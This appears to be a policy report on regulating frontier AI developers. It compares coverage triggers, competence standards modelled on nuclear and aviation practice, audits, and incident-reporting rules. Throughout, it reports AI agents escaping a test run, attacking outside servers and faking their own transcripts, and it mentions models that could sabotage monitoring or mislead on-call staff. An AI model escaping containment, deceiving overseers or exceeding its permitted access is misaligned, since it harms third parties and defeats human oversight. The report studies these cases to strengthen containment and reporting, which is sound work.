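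Revenue is a poor measure of what a start-up can afford. SB 1047 set thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs. A start-up that can raise $100 million from investors can probably find another $2 million, even if it has little revenue. Anthropic's claim about small companies was reasonable in 2025, but Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 has weakened it.

Exempting start-ups may not be safe, even if the largest companies have the most dangerous models. An accident at a start-up would do less damage, but a much higher chance of one can more than offset that.

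The protection lost through the exemption depends on which duties it waives. A careless start-up required to publish a framework could copy a leading developer's and still not know how to test its model. The exemption would give up much more protection if the law required skilled testers or a sealed test environment.

### Triggers other than computation and revenue

When it recommends new definitions, California's Department of Technology must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple that is to work out, and whether outsiders can check it. A rule aimed at careless developers also needs definitions that cover them.

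In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies based on how much they spend on AI research and development, with a threshold of, for example, $1 billion a year. They argue that much of the risk comes from how a company behaves as a whole, including how it protects its secrets and uses models it never releases. A spending threshold also stays meaningful when training methods change. New York's earlier text similarly covered companies that had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models.

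A company knows its research budget in advance and an auditor can check it, although deciding what counts as AI research would take some work. Spending is also a better measure than revenue for young companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending trigger would cover a start-up that has $80 million in revenue but spends $1.5 billion of its investors' money on research. Their approach suits the accidents of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic were careless in ways that had little to do with the size of any one model. It does nothing about a developer that spends little and catches up through distillation, and the threshold is meant to spare small companies.

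**The rules could cover any model from a covered developer.** LawAI would keep SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations for deciding who is a frontier developer, but would require those developers to report incidents with any of their general-purpose models. Its reason is that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the main model in the Hugging Face attack took more than 10^26 operations to train. If it didn't, it isn't a frontier model under SB 53. LawAI proposes this change only for reporting, though legislators could extend it to containment and monitoring. A developer whose models are all below 10^26, such as the foreign laboratory, would still have no duties.

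**Capability.** A law could apply to any model that passes a test of dangerous ability, such as building a complete attack on a web browser. This trigger tracks the danger more closely than any other, and it would cover a small developer that found a way to build such a model cheaply. But developers cannot be sure before training what a model will be able to do, and a careless developer may not know afterwards either. The inept company that tested its model with textbook questions would sincerely conclude that the law did not apply to it. The law would then miss the developers who need it most, and a defecting developer could escape it by choosing weak tests on purpose.

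Outside testers can correct this. Anyone can download and test an open-weight model, as CAISI has done with several, but only after the developer has published it. Testing a closed model requires the developer's cooperation or a legal right of access. A regulator would also have to test often, because only about a month separated Kimi K3, which never completed the browser attacks, from GLM-5.3, which could build complete attacks.

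The triggers work better in combination. The European approach uses computation as a first filter and lets officials add dangerous models that the filter misses. A legislator worried about careless developers could go further and impose inexpensive duties above a low threshold, such as 10^25 operations. Developers above it might have to register a large training run and give a government tester access before release. Expensive duties would follow only if the test found a dangerous ability, whatever the developer's revenue. The foreign laboratory would have to register, and a start-up with a harmless model would avoid most of the cost. This arrangement depends on a testing body with enough staff to examine every registered model quickly.

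All of these triggers apply only to developers, so they leave out others who handle dangerous models, such as the testers at Irregular and UK AISI. Neither organisation needed to train a frontier model to contribute to an accident.

### Minimum standards for firms that adapt models

Far more companies adapt AI models than train them. Legislators might prefer to set a minimum level of safety for these downstream firms, because those firms know what they want the model for. Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari analyzed this idea mathematically in a 2026 paper in *PNAS*. In their analysis, a regulator sets the minimum, a general-purpose developer builds a model, and a specialist firm adapts and sells it. The two companies agree beforehand how to share the revenue. The researchers found that a weak minimum on the specialist alone can make the final product less safe than no rule.

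A much simpler game shows how. Suppose each unit of safety in the final product brings in $16 million, split equally between the developer and the specialist. Supplying *x* units of safety costs a company *x*² million dollars. The developer moves first.

| Rule | Developer supplies | Specialist supplies | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 8 | $48 million | $48 million |
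| Specialist's product must reach 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 | $56 million | $7 million |
| Developer must supply 5, and the product must reach 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 | $55 million | $55 million |

Without a rule, each company stops at four units, because a fifth would cost it $9 million and earn it only $8 million. Setting a minimum of seven lowers safety, even though the product already reaches eight, because the developer now knows that the specialist must make up any shortfall. The developer therefore supplies nothing, which saves it $16 million in costs and loses it only $8 million in revenue. The specialist supplies all seven units for a small profit.

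The last row illustrates their other main finding, that suitable minimum requirements for both companies can improve safety and leave both better off. Each would gain from more safety if the other paid for part of it, and the rule lets each count on the other to pay.

This is theory, and a real developer with thousands of customers may not adjust its safety work to the rules that some of them face. The effect also occurs only if the minimum is high enough to tempt the developer to cut back but lower than the level of safety the two companies would have reached without it.

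Under one reading of SB 53, fine-tuning makes the retailer a large frontier developer with every duty, while the start-up that built its model has only a few. This does limited harm while the duties consist mostly of publishing documents. But if a legislature added a minimum safety standard and kept the same scope, the start-up could leave the work of meeting it to a retailer that knows much less about the model.

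## Setting and testing a minimum standard of competence

A law that covers the right developers must also state what competence it requires and how developers will prove they have it. Regulators of nuclear power and aviation have set such standards for decades, and accidents have exposed gaps in them.

### The licensed operators of Three Mile Island

Anyone who runs the controls of a commercial reactor in the United States needs a personal licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Candidates sit a written exam, show an examiner that they can carry out tasks around the plant, and handle simulated emergencies as part of a crew. The licence is for a particular plant and lasts six years. To keep it, operators take an operating test every year and a written exam at least every two years. Anyone who fails must retrain and pass a retest before returning to the controls.

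Licensed operators were on duty at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, when a stuck valve let cooling water escape from the reactor. They misread their instruments, thought the reactor held too much water and cut back the emergency supply. About half of the core melted. A presidential commission led by John Kemeny found that the plant's candidates had scored above the national average on the licensing examination. But the simulator the operators trained on could not reproduce the combination of rising water level and falling pressure that they saw that morning.

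The operators had met the standard, but the standard did not cover the emergency they faced. An AI examiner could easily repeat this mistake by checking only that staff know the written procedure for stopping a model. At OpenAI in June 2026, it was harder to recognise from an alarm that the run needed stopping. The NRC later required simulators that behave like the operators' own plant. An AI regulator could build its scenarios from real incidents and add a new one after each accident.

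### Peer review among nuclear companies

Kemeny's commission also urged the power companies to set and police their own standards of excellence. The companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December, and every company with a nuclear plant joined. About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant, including experienced staff from other companies, to watch operators, maintenance crews and managers. It then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. INPO keeps the grades from the public, but the chief executives hear one another's grades at a private meeting.

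The political scientist Joseph Rees studied this system in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the companies' belief that an accident at any plant would turn the public and the regulator against all of them. Each company therefore had a selfish reason to care about the worst-run plant, like the citizens of Hirshleifer's island, who all depend on the lowest sea wall.

Rees thinks this common interest worked partly because the NRC backed it. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. The NRC shut the plant down in March 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. After the shutdown, INPO's president attacked the company's recovery plan, and pressure from peers helped to remove the company's chairman and president, who both left in 1988.

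American reactors ran much better in the following years. A typical reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year in 1980 and fewer than twice by the early 1990s. Average output rose from 56 per cent of capacity in 1980 to 88 per cent in 2000. INPO's contribution is hard to measure, because the NRC tightened its own rules in the same period and every operator was a member, which left no comparison group. Peer reviewers also miss problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin liner. The leak had gone on for years despite visits from both INPO and the NRC.

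AI developers also suffer to some extent from each other's accidents, since OpenAI's accident at Hugging Face led to demands for action on all the leading companies. But the nuclear companies lost little by showing each other their control rooms because they mostly sold electricity in separate regions, while AI developers compete for the same customers. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Elon Musk suggested in September 2026 that the leading American and Chinese developers test each other's models before release. Reviewers from a rival would learn a lot about unreleased models, so developers will probably accept peer review more readily from a separate body with its own staff.

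### Reaching weak airlines through their governments

An airline needs an *air operator certificate* from its own country before it may carry paying passengers. It must show that it has qualified managers, trained crews, manuals and arrangements for maintenance. In the United States, Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) inspectors also watch the applicant at work, so an airline with excellent manuals can still fail. The airline normally has to fly at least 50 hours of trial flights, and its cabin crew have 15 seconds to open half of an aircraft's emergency exits and get the slides ready.

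A certificate can also become outdated as an airline grows. ValuJet started in 1993 with two aircraft and had about 50 when one of them caught fire and crashed near Miami in May 1996, killing all 110 people on board. A maintenance contractor had packed oxygen generators unsafely. Investigators blamed the contractor, ValuJet's failure to supervise it, and the FAA. Three months before the crash, FAA staff had suggested considering whether to recertify the airline from scratch. AI developers can grow as quickly and rely as heavily on contractors, as Anthropic did on Irregular's test environments, so examining a company only when it enters the market would not be enough.

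An airline's certificate may be weak evidence that it is safe if the aviation authority that issued it is poor. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, therefore audits the authorities. Since 1999 its auditors have checked whether each country has adequate laws, enough qualified inspectors, and a working system for licensing airlines and correcting safety problems. ICAO can publish the serious failings it finds, but it cannot ground an airline.

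The FAA has more leverage because airlines want to fly to the United States. Since 1992 it has assessed foreign aviation authorities, and airlines from a country that fails cannot add American routes. Thailand failed in December 2015, a few months after ICAO issued a warning about it. The Thai authority then re-examined its airlines and issued new certificates to those that passed. ICAO withdrew its warning in 2017, and the FAA restored Thailand's rating in 2025. Well-run airlines in a country that fails also suffer, which gives them a reason to press their government to improve.

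A similar arrangement for AI would audit national testing bodies and let countries recognise approvals only from those that passed. It would be weaker than in aviation, because a regulator can refuse to let an aircraft land, while anyone can download an open-weight model from abroad. The closest a government could come to refusing a landing would be to forbid cloud companies to host models from a developer whose national regulator had failed an audit. This would reduce the developer's sales in that country but would not stop people from running the models on their own computers.

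### What the AI schemes examine

The table compares six schemes for examining AI developers. Three are proposals, the Illinois audits are required by law but have not started, and the other two are formally voluntary American arrangements.

| Scheme | What the examiner checks | Examiner | If the developer fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing proposal (2023) | Compliance with safety standards before release, and possibly before training | Government regulator | No licence, or loss of an existing one |
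| Illinois audits (from 2028) | Compliance with the law, including the developer's own safety framework | Auditor hired by the developer | Fine of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Internal controls on models | Auditor hired by the developer, and a board committee | No announced penalty |
| American pre-release review (from June 2026) | How well the model can hack | Treasury and security agencies | No formal penalty, but the government has pressed for restricted releases |
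| Standards body proposed by Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis (July 2026) | The model's abilities before release | Industry body led from the United States | Depends on the powers it gets |
| Proposal for federal examiners inside companies (November 2026) | Whether safeguards match the model's hazard level | Federal staff | Clear penalties only for military and intelligence uses |

Anderljung and colleagues made the oldest of these proposals, for licensing, in 2023. A licence lets the regulator check a developer before anyone is at risk, whereas a fine comes only after the developer has broken a rule. They compared a licence to release a model with the approval of a new drug. A separate licence to develop one could require security against theft, a register of incidents and a risk assessment before each training run. Their main reasons for licensing development were that someone could steal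 a model before release and that companies use models internally long before customers see them. The Hugging Face attack, by a research model that OpenAI never released, supports the second reason.

They did not think that the models of 2023 justified licensing. They wrote that it would be warranted only for activities that could cause large-scale harm, and only where weaker rules looked inadequate. They worried that early rules would lock in immature methods, burden small developers and leave a regulator with little expertise dependent on the companies it was supposed to control. The first condition, the potential for large-scale harm, is closer to being met now that models can build complete cyberattacks.

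Some members of Congress want to go at least as far. Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). It would also override state AI laws, so it could end the Illinois audits before they begin. The Ban Superintelligence Act would require a federal permit for work on "advanced" AI and give a new department complete access to developers' computers and buildings (Wilkins, 2026, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*). The worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years, which might deter a defecting developer but would do little to help a careless one meet the standard.

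### Audits and paper compliance

Illinois will require every large frontier developer to pay for an independent audit each year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes detailed rules on the auditor's competence and conflicts of interest, and on publishing the report. A federal standard can replace the Illinois rules only if it requires audits at least as rigorous.

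An auditor can confirm that a company has followed its framework, but the company wrote the framework. Suppose the company promises in it to "review alerts from automated monitoring promptly". Staff who looked at an alert within an hour and let the run continue would have kept that promise. The audit would be much more useful if the company promised that staff would stop a run within a stated time, because an auditor could then test whether they can.

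Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, warns of a "checkbox exercise" in an interview with Rubio-Licht. Bogen argues that outside evaluators can find faults, but that they need agreed measurements, a way to report failures to outsiders and a rule that makes the company fix them. The Illinois audits produce a published report but, like the rest of the Illinois law, rely on fines to make companies act. For a company with revenue of $40 billion, a $1 million fine is 0.0025 per cent of revenue.

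### Voluntary schemes and who joins them

The White House accord has an even weaker sanction. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities in late September 2026. They agreed to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, give oversight staff enough authority, submit to outside audits and have a board committee review progress. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

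*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the companies set. By 31 December 2026, each must form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each must have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting. The auditors could therefore be hired a month before there are any standards to audit against, and they have no deadline for finishing.

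The accord could still improve matters at the six companies. Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, considers it in many ways a positive step that leaves questions open. Its promise to give oversight staff authority also addresses a weakness. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored employees' concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face attack.

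But the accord binds only the companies that signed it, which are among the richest and most expert in the industry. Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek have not signed, and neither has any start-up. INPO was also formally voluntary, but it covered the weakest plants because every company joined, and it was backed by a regulator that could close a plant. An AI accord is likely to have that reach only if developers that stay out lose something, such as access to cloud computing or government contracts.

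The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), Hassabis's model for a standards body, avoids this problem, at least in finance. It examines American stockbrokers, inspects their firms and can expel them. The industry pays for it, but the law requires most firms that deal with the public to join, and a government agency supervises it. Rubio-Licht reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an AI version in September. Without compulsory membership and a similar power to expel, such a body could not force a careless developer to be tested.

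### The American pre-release review

An executive order of June 2026 required the Treasury and two security agencies to develop a secret test of how well a model can hack, and to set a score above which it becomes a "covered frontier model" (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The developer may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before release. The order says it does not authorise "mandatory governmental licensing" (quoted in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*).

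Events made the review look less voluntary. In June the government banned foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which the Brennan Center (2026) called chaotic. Under pressure from the administration, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to organisations that the government had vetted (Stratfor, *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026). *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI...* (Conner, 2026) and *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) both describe the result as licensing in practice. Its legal basis is weak. Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop a compulsory permit scheme without a statute behind it, and the Harvard Law Review doubts that export-control law fits.

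The review is a poor test of competence because it measures how dangerous the model is. A developer with no idea how to contain its models could pass if its current one was bad at hacking, while a very careful developer with a strong model could face a delay. The regulator does need to know the hazard to decide how much competence to require, but someone still has to examine the developer. The review also comes just before release, too late to prevent accidents during training and testing.

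Secrecy makes the framework even less useful to developers who want to improve. The government finished it in August and had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) points out that the order sets no time limits for the government's answers and leaves developers little means of challenging a decision. There is a good reason to keep the test questions secret, since developers could train their models on them, but the required skills, the pass mark and the deadline for a decision could be public, as they are for a driving test.

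### Examiners inside the company

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy paper from November that names no author, comes closest to the nuclear model. It is separate from the six principles described in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). The November paper proposes that government scientists and security agencies publish a scale of AI hazards within six months, with required safeguards for each level. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would test it against real incidents. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies while models are being built, with full access to the companies' buildings and models.

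An on-site examiner could have asked in June why OpenAI's staff were letting the test run continue, instead of reading about it in August. But the paper does not specify whether the examiner could have stopped the run. Its penalties for hiding risks or recklessly ignoring warnings apply only to AI for high-risk military and intelligence work, which leaves out most of what these companies do.

Examiners who spend years with one company may come to see its problems as the company does, a process known as *regulatory capture*. Dependence on the company's knowledge can have the same effect. The FAA let Boeing's own employees carry out much of the certification of the 737 MAX, and did not fully understand the flight-control software that contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The NRC moves its resident inspectors to a new plant after at most seven years. Anderljung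 and colleagues recommend rotating staff in this way and requiring a waiting period before regulators may take jobs with the companies they regulated.

These measures help only if the government can hire good examiners. It has renamed its AI testing centre, formerly CAISI, twice, and Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, objects that the centre is still part of the Commerce Department. A test with a measurable result offers some protection against regulatory capture, because an examiner who is friendly to the developer cannot easily record 40 minutes as 15.

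### A specimen standard

In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of the British House of Commons says current regulation lacks, among other things, enforceable containment, safety evidence before release and a power to stop. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require developers to secure their systems. The draft standard below turns some of these demands into tests that an outsider can watch. It would apply to any organisation that trains a model with dangerous abilities or tests one with its safeguards off, including contractors and government testers. The numbers are starting points for a regulator to adjust after trials.

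| The organisation must be able to | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Find dangerous abilities | The examiner supplies ten models, each with a different hidden ability | Its testers demonstrate at least eight of the abilities |
| Contain a model | An outside team, using AI agents, spends five days trying to reach the internet from inside the test environment | No way out, and an alarm when the team gets through the first barrier |
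| Notice and halt a runaway test | Without warning, the examiner starts a harmless program that acts like an escaping agent and copies itself | Staff get an alarm within 15 minutes and stop every copy within an hour |
| Resist pressure to restart | After a drill, a manager asks to resume testing before anyone has found the cause | Someone with no stake in the results refuses |
| Trace an attack | The examiner sends server records from an invented victim | Within 24 hours, staff correctly establish whether their own agents were responsible |
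| Supervise contractors | The examiner repeats the halt drill in a contractor's test environment | The same times apply |

The person on call and the head of containment would also need personal licences, as reactor operators do. Every year they would take a simulator test on their own organisation's monitoring system, with scenarios based on past accidents.

The first test is for the inept company that asked its model textbook questions. Its staff would find few of the hidden abilities and learn that their method did not work before they relied on it for a release. OpenAI would probably have failed the halt, restart and tracing tests in the summer of 2026.

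Chance affects the results, so the regulator has to choose the number of trials carefully. A team that finds each hidden ability 90 per cent of the time has a 93 per cent chance of finding at least eight out of ten. A team that finds each one half the time has only a 5 per cent chance. A single halt drill is much less informative. If an organisation misses one alarm in five, and the drills are independent, then

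chance of passing *n* drills in a row = 0.8^*n*

This is 80 per cent for one drill, 33 per cent for five and 7 per cent for 12. The examiner should therefore run about one drill a month. Frequent drills may lead staff to assume that a real alarm is another exercise, so staff should have to stop the run before finding out which it is.

An organisation that fails would lose permission for the activity it failed at. If its testers missed the hidden abilities, outside testers would have to examine its models until its own staff passed. If it could not halt the imitation agent in time, it would have to stop testing models with their safeguards off. The regulator would give it written reasons, a retest date and a right of appeal, and would not fine it for an honest failure. After repeated failures, the regulator could bar it from training more dangerous models.

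### Can anyone examine AI safety yet?

Critics can fairly object that AI safety has no settled science on which to test developers. Nobody can yet prove that a model will behave well in every situation, and a developer could pass all six tests and still have a badly misaligned model. Anderljung and colleagues made a similar point about tests for dangerous abilities, which in 2023 were not standardised and relied heavily on the tester's judgement.

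The specimen avoids much of this difficulty because it examines what the organisation does when a model misbehaves. Measuring how long it takes to stop a program doesn't require a theory of alignment. The containment test is less certain, because five days of attack by today's agents may miss weaknesses that next year's model will find. The pass mark therefore requires both a sealed environment and an alarm after the first barrier, and the organisation would have to retake the test before working with a much stronger model.

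As at Three Mile Island, the most serious gap may be an emergency the examination does not cover. A model might sabotage the monitoring system or persuade the person on call that nothing is wrong. The regulator can add such scenarios as researchers demonstrate them, but a pass would still show only that the organisation can handle the failures its examiners have thought of.

### The cost for small developers

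The standard would be a barrier to entry. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes at least five people, since a week has 168 hours and each person works about 40. If each costs $400,000 a year, that post alone costs $2 million a year.

A minimum standard is a barrier to entry, and part of that barrier is intentional, because a developer that cannot stop its own model should not be working with a dangerous one. The standard does harm when it adds costs without improving safety, for example if the leading companies persuaded the regulator to require monitoring software that they make. The regulator can limit this harm by specifying the results it requires and letting developers choose how to achieve them. It can also publish practice versions of the tests, and Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies for smaller organisations.

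A small developer might also rent a sealed, staffed test environment from a company that has already passed. Ten developers sharing one on-call team would each pay about $200,000. As ValuJet's history shows, they would still need someone who could tell whether the contractor was doing its job. A flaw in the shared environment could also cause accidents at all ten at the same time.

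## Making developers report mistakes and bear their cost

Developers that pass every test will still have accidents, and others can learn from an accident only if they hear about it. A developer that expects a fine or a lawsuit has a reason to keep quiet. Aviation regulators have worked on this problem for fifty years.

### How aviation separates mistakes from recklessness

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what the controller's clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for passing the warning on to TWA.

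United's escape was a *near miss*, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts both near misses and harmful events as incidents, and notes that there was still no agreed definition of an AI incident in July 2025.

The FAA set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. The next year NASA, which cannot punish pilots, began receiving the reports instead. Under this Aviation Safety Reporting System, NASA's analysts remove names and identifying details, look for hazards and send out warnings. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew have filed more than two million reports.

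In return, the FAA waives the penalty for a violation if it meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal that the person lacks competence or qualifications.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The person reported to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

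The FAA can still investigate using evidence from other sources and record the violation, but the pilot keeps their licence and pays no fine. NASA passes on reports of crimes and accidents with the names attached.

Airlines have a separate scheme for violations by the company itself. The FAA does not fine the airline if the violation was inadvertent and raises no doubt about the airline's fitness to operate. To qualify, the airline must also tell the FAA as soon as it discovers the violation and before the agency hears of it elsewhere, stop the violation immediately, and carry out a lasting fix that the FAA accepts.

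Since 2015 the FAA has also treated many violations leniently even when nobody reported them in advance. Its Compliance Program uses training or better procedures to correct violations caused by flawed procedures, simple mistakes, lack of understanding or diminished skills, provided the pilot or company is willing and able to fix the problem. The FAA takes formal enforcement action against intentional or reckless conduct, and may do so against people who repeat a violation or fail to correct it.

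The gentle approach can become lax. In 2021 the US transportation department's inspector general found that FAA inspectors had accepted explanations from American Airlines that missed the root cause of maintenance failures. The inspectors had also closed cases before the airline made its fixes.

### The same conditions applied to an AI developer

These rules don't excuse incompetence. A pilot whose mistake shows a lack of skill loses the waiver and may have to take a new test. An AI regulator could treat an honest failure to contain a model like a failed drill. It wouldn't fine the developer, but it would bar the developer from running more such tests until it passes a drill.

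The Hugging Face attack would be a hard case under the airlines' conditions. OpenAI had not intended the attack and told the public a day after tracing it. But Hugging Face had announced the break-in four days before OpenAI traced it, so a regulator could already have known about the attack, though not who was responsible. Under the pilots' ten-day limit, much would depend on when OpenAI should have known. If the ten days ran from the alarm on 27 June, the deadline would have been 7 July, before the agents had reached Hugging Face's production servers.

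OpenAI restarted its hacking tests two days after finding that an intruder had controlled one of its servers. Recklessness usually means recognising a serious risk and taking it anyway, so whether the restart was reckless depends on what the person who approved it knew. If that person thought the team had fixed the problem, the restart was an error of judgement, but if they knew that nobody had explained the intrusion, it looks much more like recklessness. An investigator would need the messages from those two days to decide, which is one reason to require developers to keep such records.

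The RubyGems attack is easier to classify because outside researchers identified OpenAI's agents four months later, and any disclosure after that would have come too late to qualify for protection. Such a rule gives developers a strong reason to search their own records before anyone else finds the evidence.

### What the law required OpenAI to report

California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. LawAI describes four kinds:

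1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters, or alters or steals them, and this causes death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

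The developer has 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). From the start of 2027, New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours, but they use essentially the same definition of a reportable incident. Fischer and Presta find that no escape by an AI agent so far has clearly met that definition.

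The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Legislators wrote this definition for finished AI products and didn't adapt it when they added rules for the underlying models. "Property" seems to mean physical objects, so LawAI thinks a literal reading would exclude many cyberattacks.

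The European Commission reads the definition more broadly. Its guidelines include serious model-related cybersecurity breaches, such as cyberattacks or a model copying its own parameters out of a secure environment. The guidelines don't bind courts or companies, but they matter because only the Commission enforces these rules.

| Definition | The Hugging Face attack | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, theft of or tampering with parameters | No injury | No |
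| SB 53, catastrophic harm | Far below the threshold | No |
| SB 53, loss of control | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt | No |
| SB 53, deception | Some agents faked their own transcripts, but the increase in catastrophic risk is a matter of judgement | Arguable |
| EU Act, literal reading | No physical damage | Probably not |
| EU Act, Commission's reading | Agents carried out a cyberattack | Probably |

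Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California officials decided the attack did not meet the state's threshold. If it had, SB 53 would have required the developer to report only the date, the reason the incident qualified, whether it involved internal use, and a "short and plain" description. OpenAI's voluntary technical report was far more useful than that would have been.

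It is uncertain how far the EU Act covers unreleased models, and one of them did most of the damage in this incident. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI had released it on 9 July, two days before the agents got into the production servers. LawAI argues that Sol's part in the attack brought the whole incident under the Act, including the unreleased model's role. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

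When the law is unclear, companies choose when to disclose. OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia's government that an agent had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to reveal that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

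Anthropic was more forthcoming after its models submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department. It reported the incident to the government itself, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). A White House task force then announced that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and assigned an official to design the reporting process. But no federal statute clearly requires such reports.

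### Reporting events that anyone can observe

LawAI's main proposal for SB 53 is to replace judgements about risk with events that a developer can observe. A developer would have to report whenever

- someone gains access to an unreleased model's parameters, alters them or steals them;
- a model gets round its developer's controls;
- a model carries out a cyberattack on its own;
- a model damages or disrupts critical infrastructure.

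The duty would apply even if no one was harmed. The Hugging Face attack would have qualified twice. Developers would also have to report near misses and anything else they considered important to public safety. The Office of Emergency Services could add categories by regulation.

The near-miss rule depends on developers noticing their near misses, and careless developers are bad at this. LawAI would therefore require reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that a company could not avoid reporting them by not looking for them. A regulator could check these procedures with unannounced halt drills.

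Reports are of little use if nobody can follow them up. LawAI's proposal would let the Office of Emergency Services demand records and testimony, tell a developer which questions to investigate, bring in outside experts to examine its systems, and publish findings. Developers would have to keep evidence for five years. The state could also send confidential alerts to other companies with the same weakness, which United could not do for TWA. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* makes similar recommendations and also proposes independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases and better ways to trace an agent to its developer.

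The main weakness of LawAI's definition is probably that it covers too many incidents. An agent that tries another method when a tool fails may technically be getting round a control, and agents do this constantly. Axios has reported that companies and outside researchers are examining tens of thousands of cases of problematic behaviour. If each needed a full report within 72 hours, the state's analysts would struggle to find the few that mattered.

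*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) suggests combining mandatory, voluntary and public reports. A regulator could require prompt, detailed reports of attacks on outsiders, stolen model parameters and models escaping to the internet, and collect the rest in a simple monthly file. Analysts could then search the file for patterns, as NASA analysts do with pilots' reports.

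California has started to revise its definition. On 18 September, Governor Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which asked officials to recommend changes that would cover loss-of-control incidents like the recent ones. The results, announced on 18 November in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), include wider incident reporting and a state power to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency.

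These are recommendations, so the old definition stands until the legislature changes it. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Wolffe (2026), in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules*, reports that Newsom plans another order so that agencies can start preparing before the new laws pass. OpenAI has itself asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (2026).

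### Whether to protect developers who report

A *safe harbour* is a rule that protects a company from some legal consequences if it meets set conditions, such as reporting promptly. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* recommends one because developers are reluctant to disclose anything that could increase their legal exposure. It also suggests that developers pay a deposit when they join a reporting scheme and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith.

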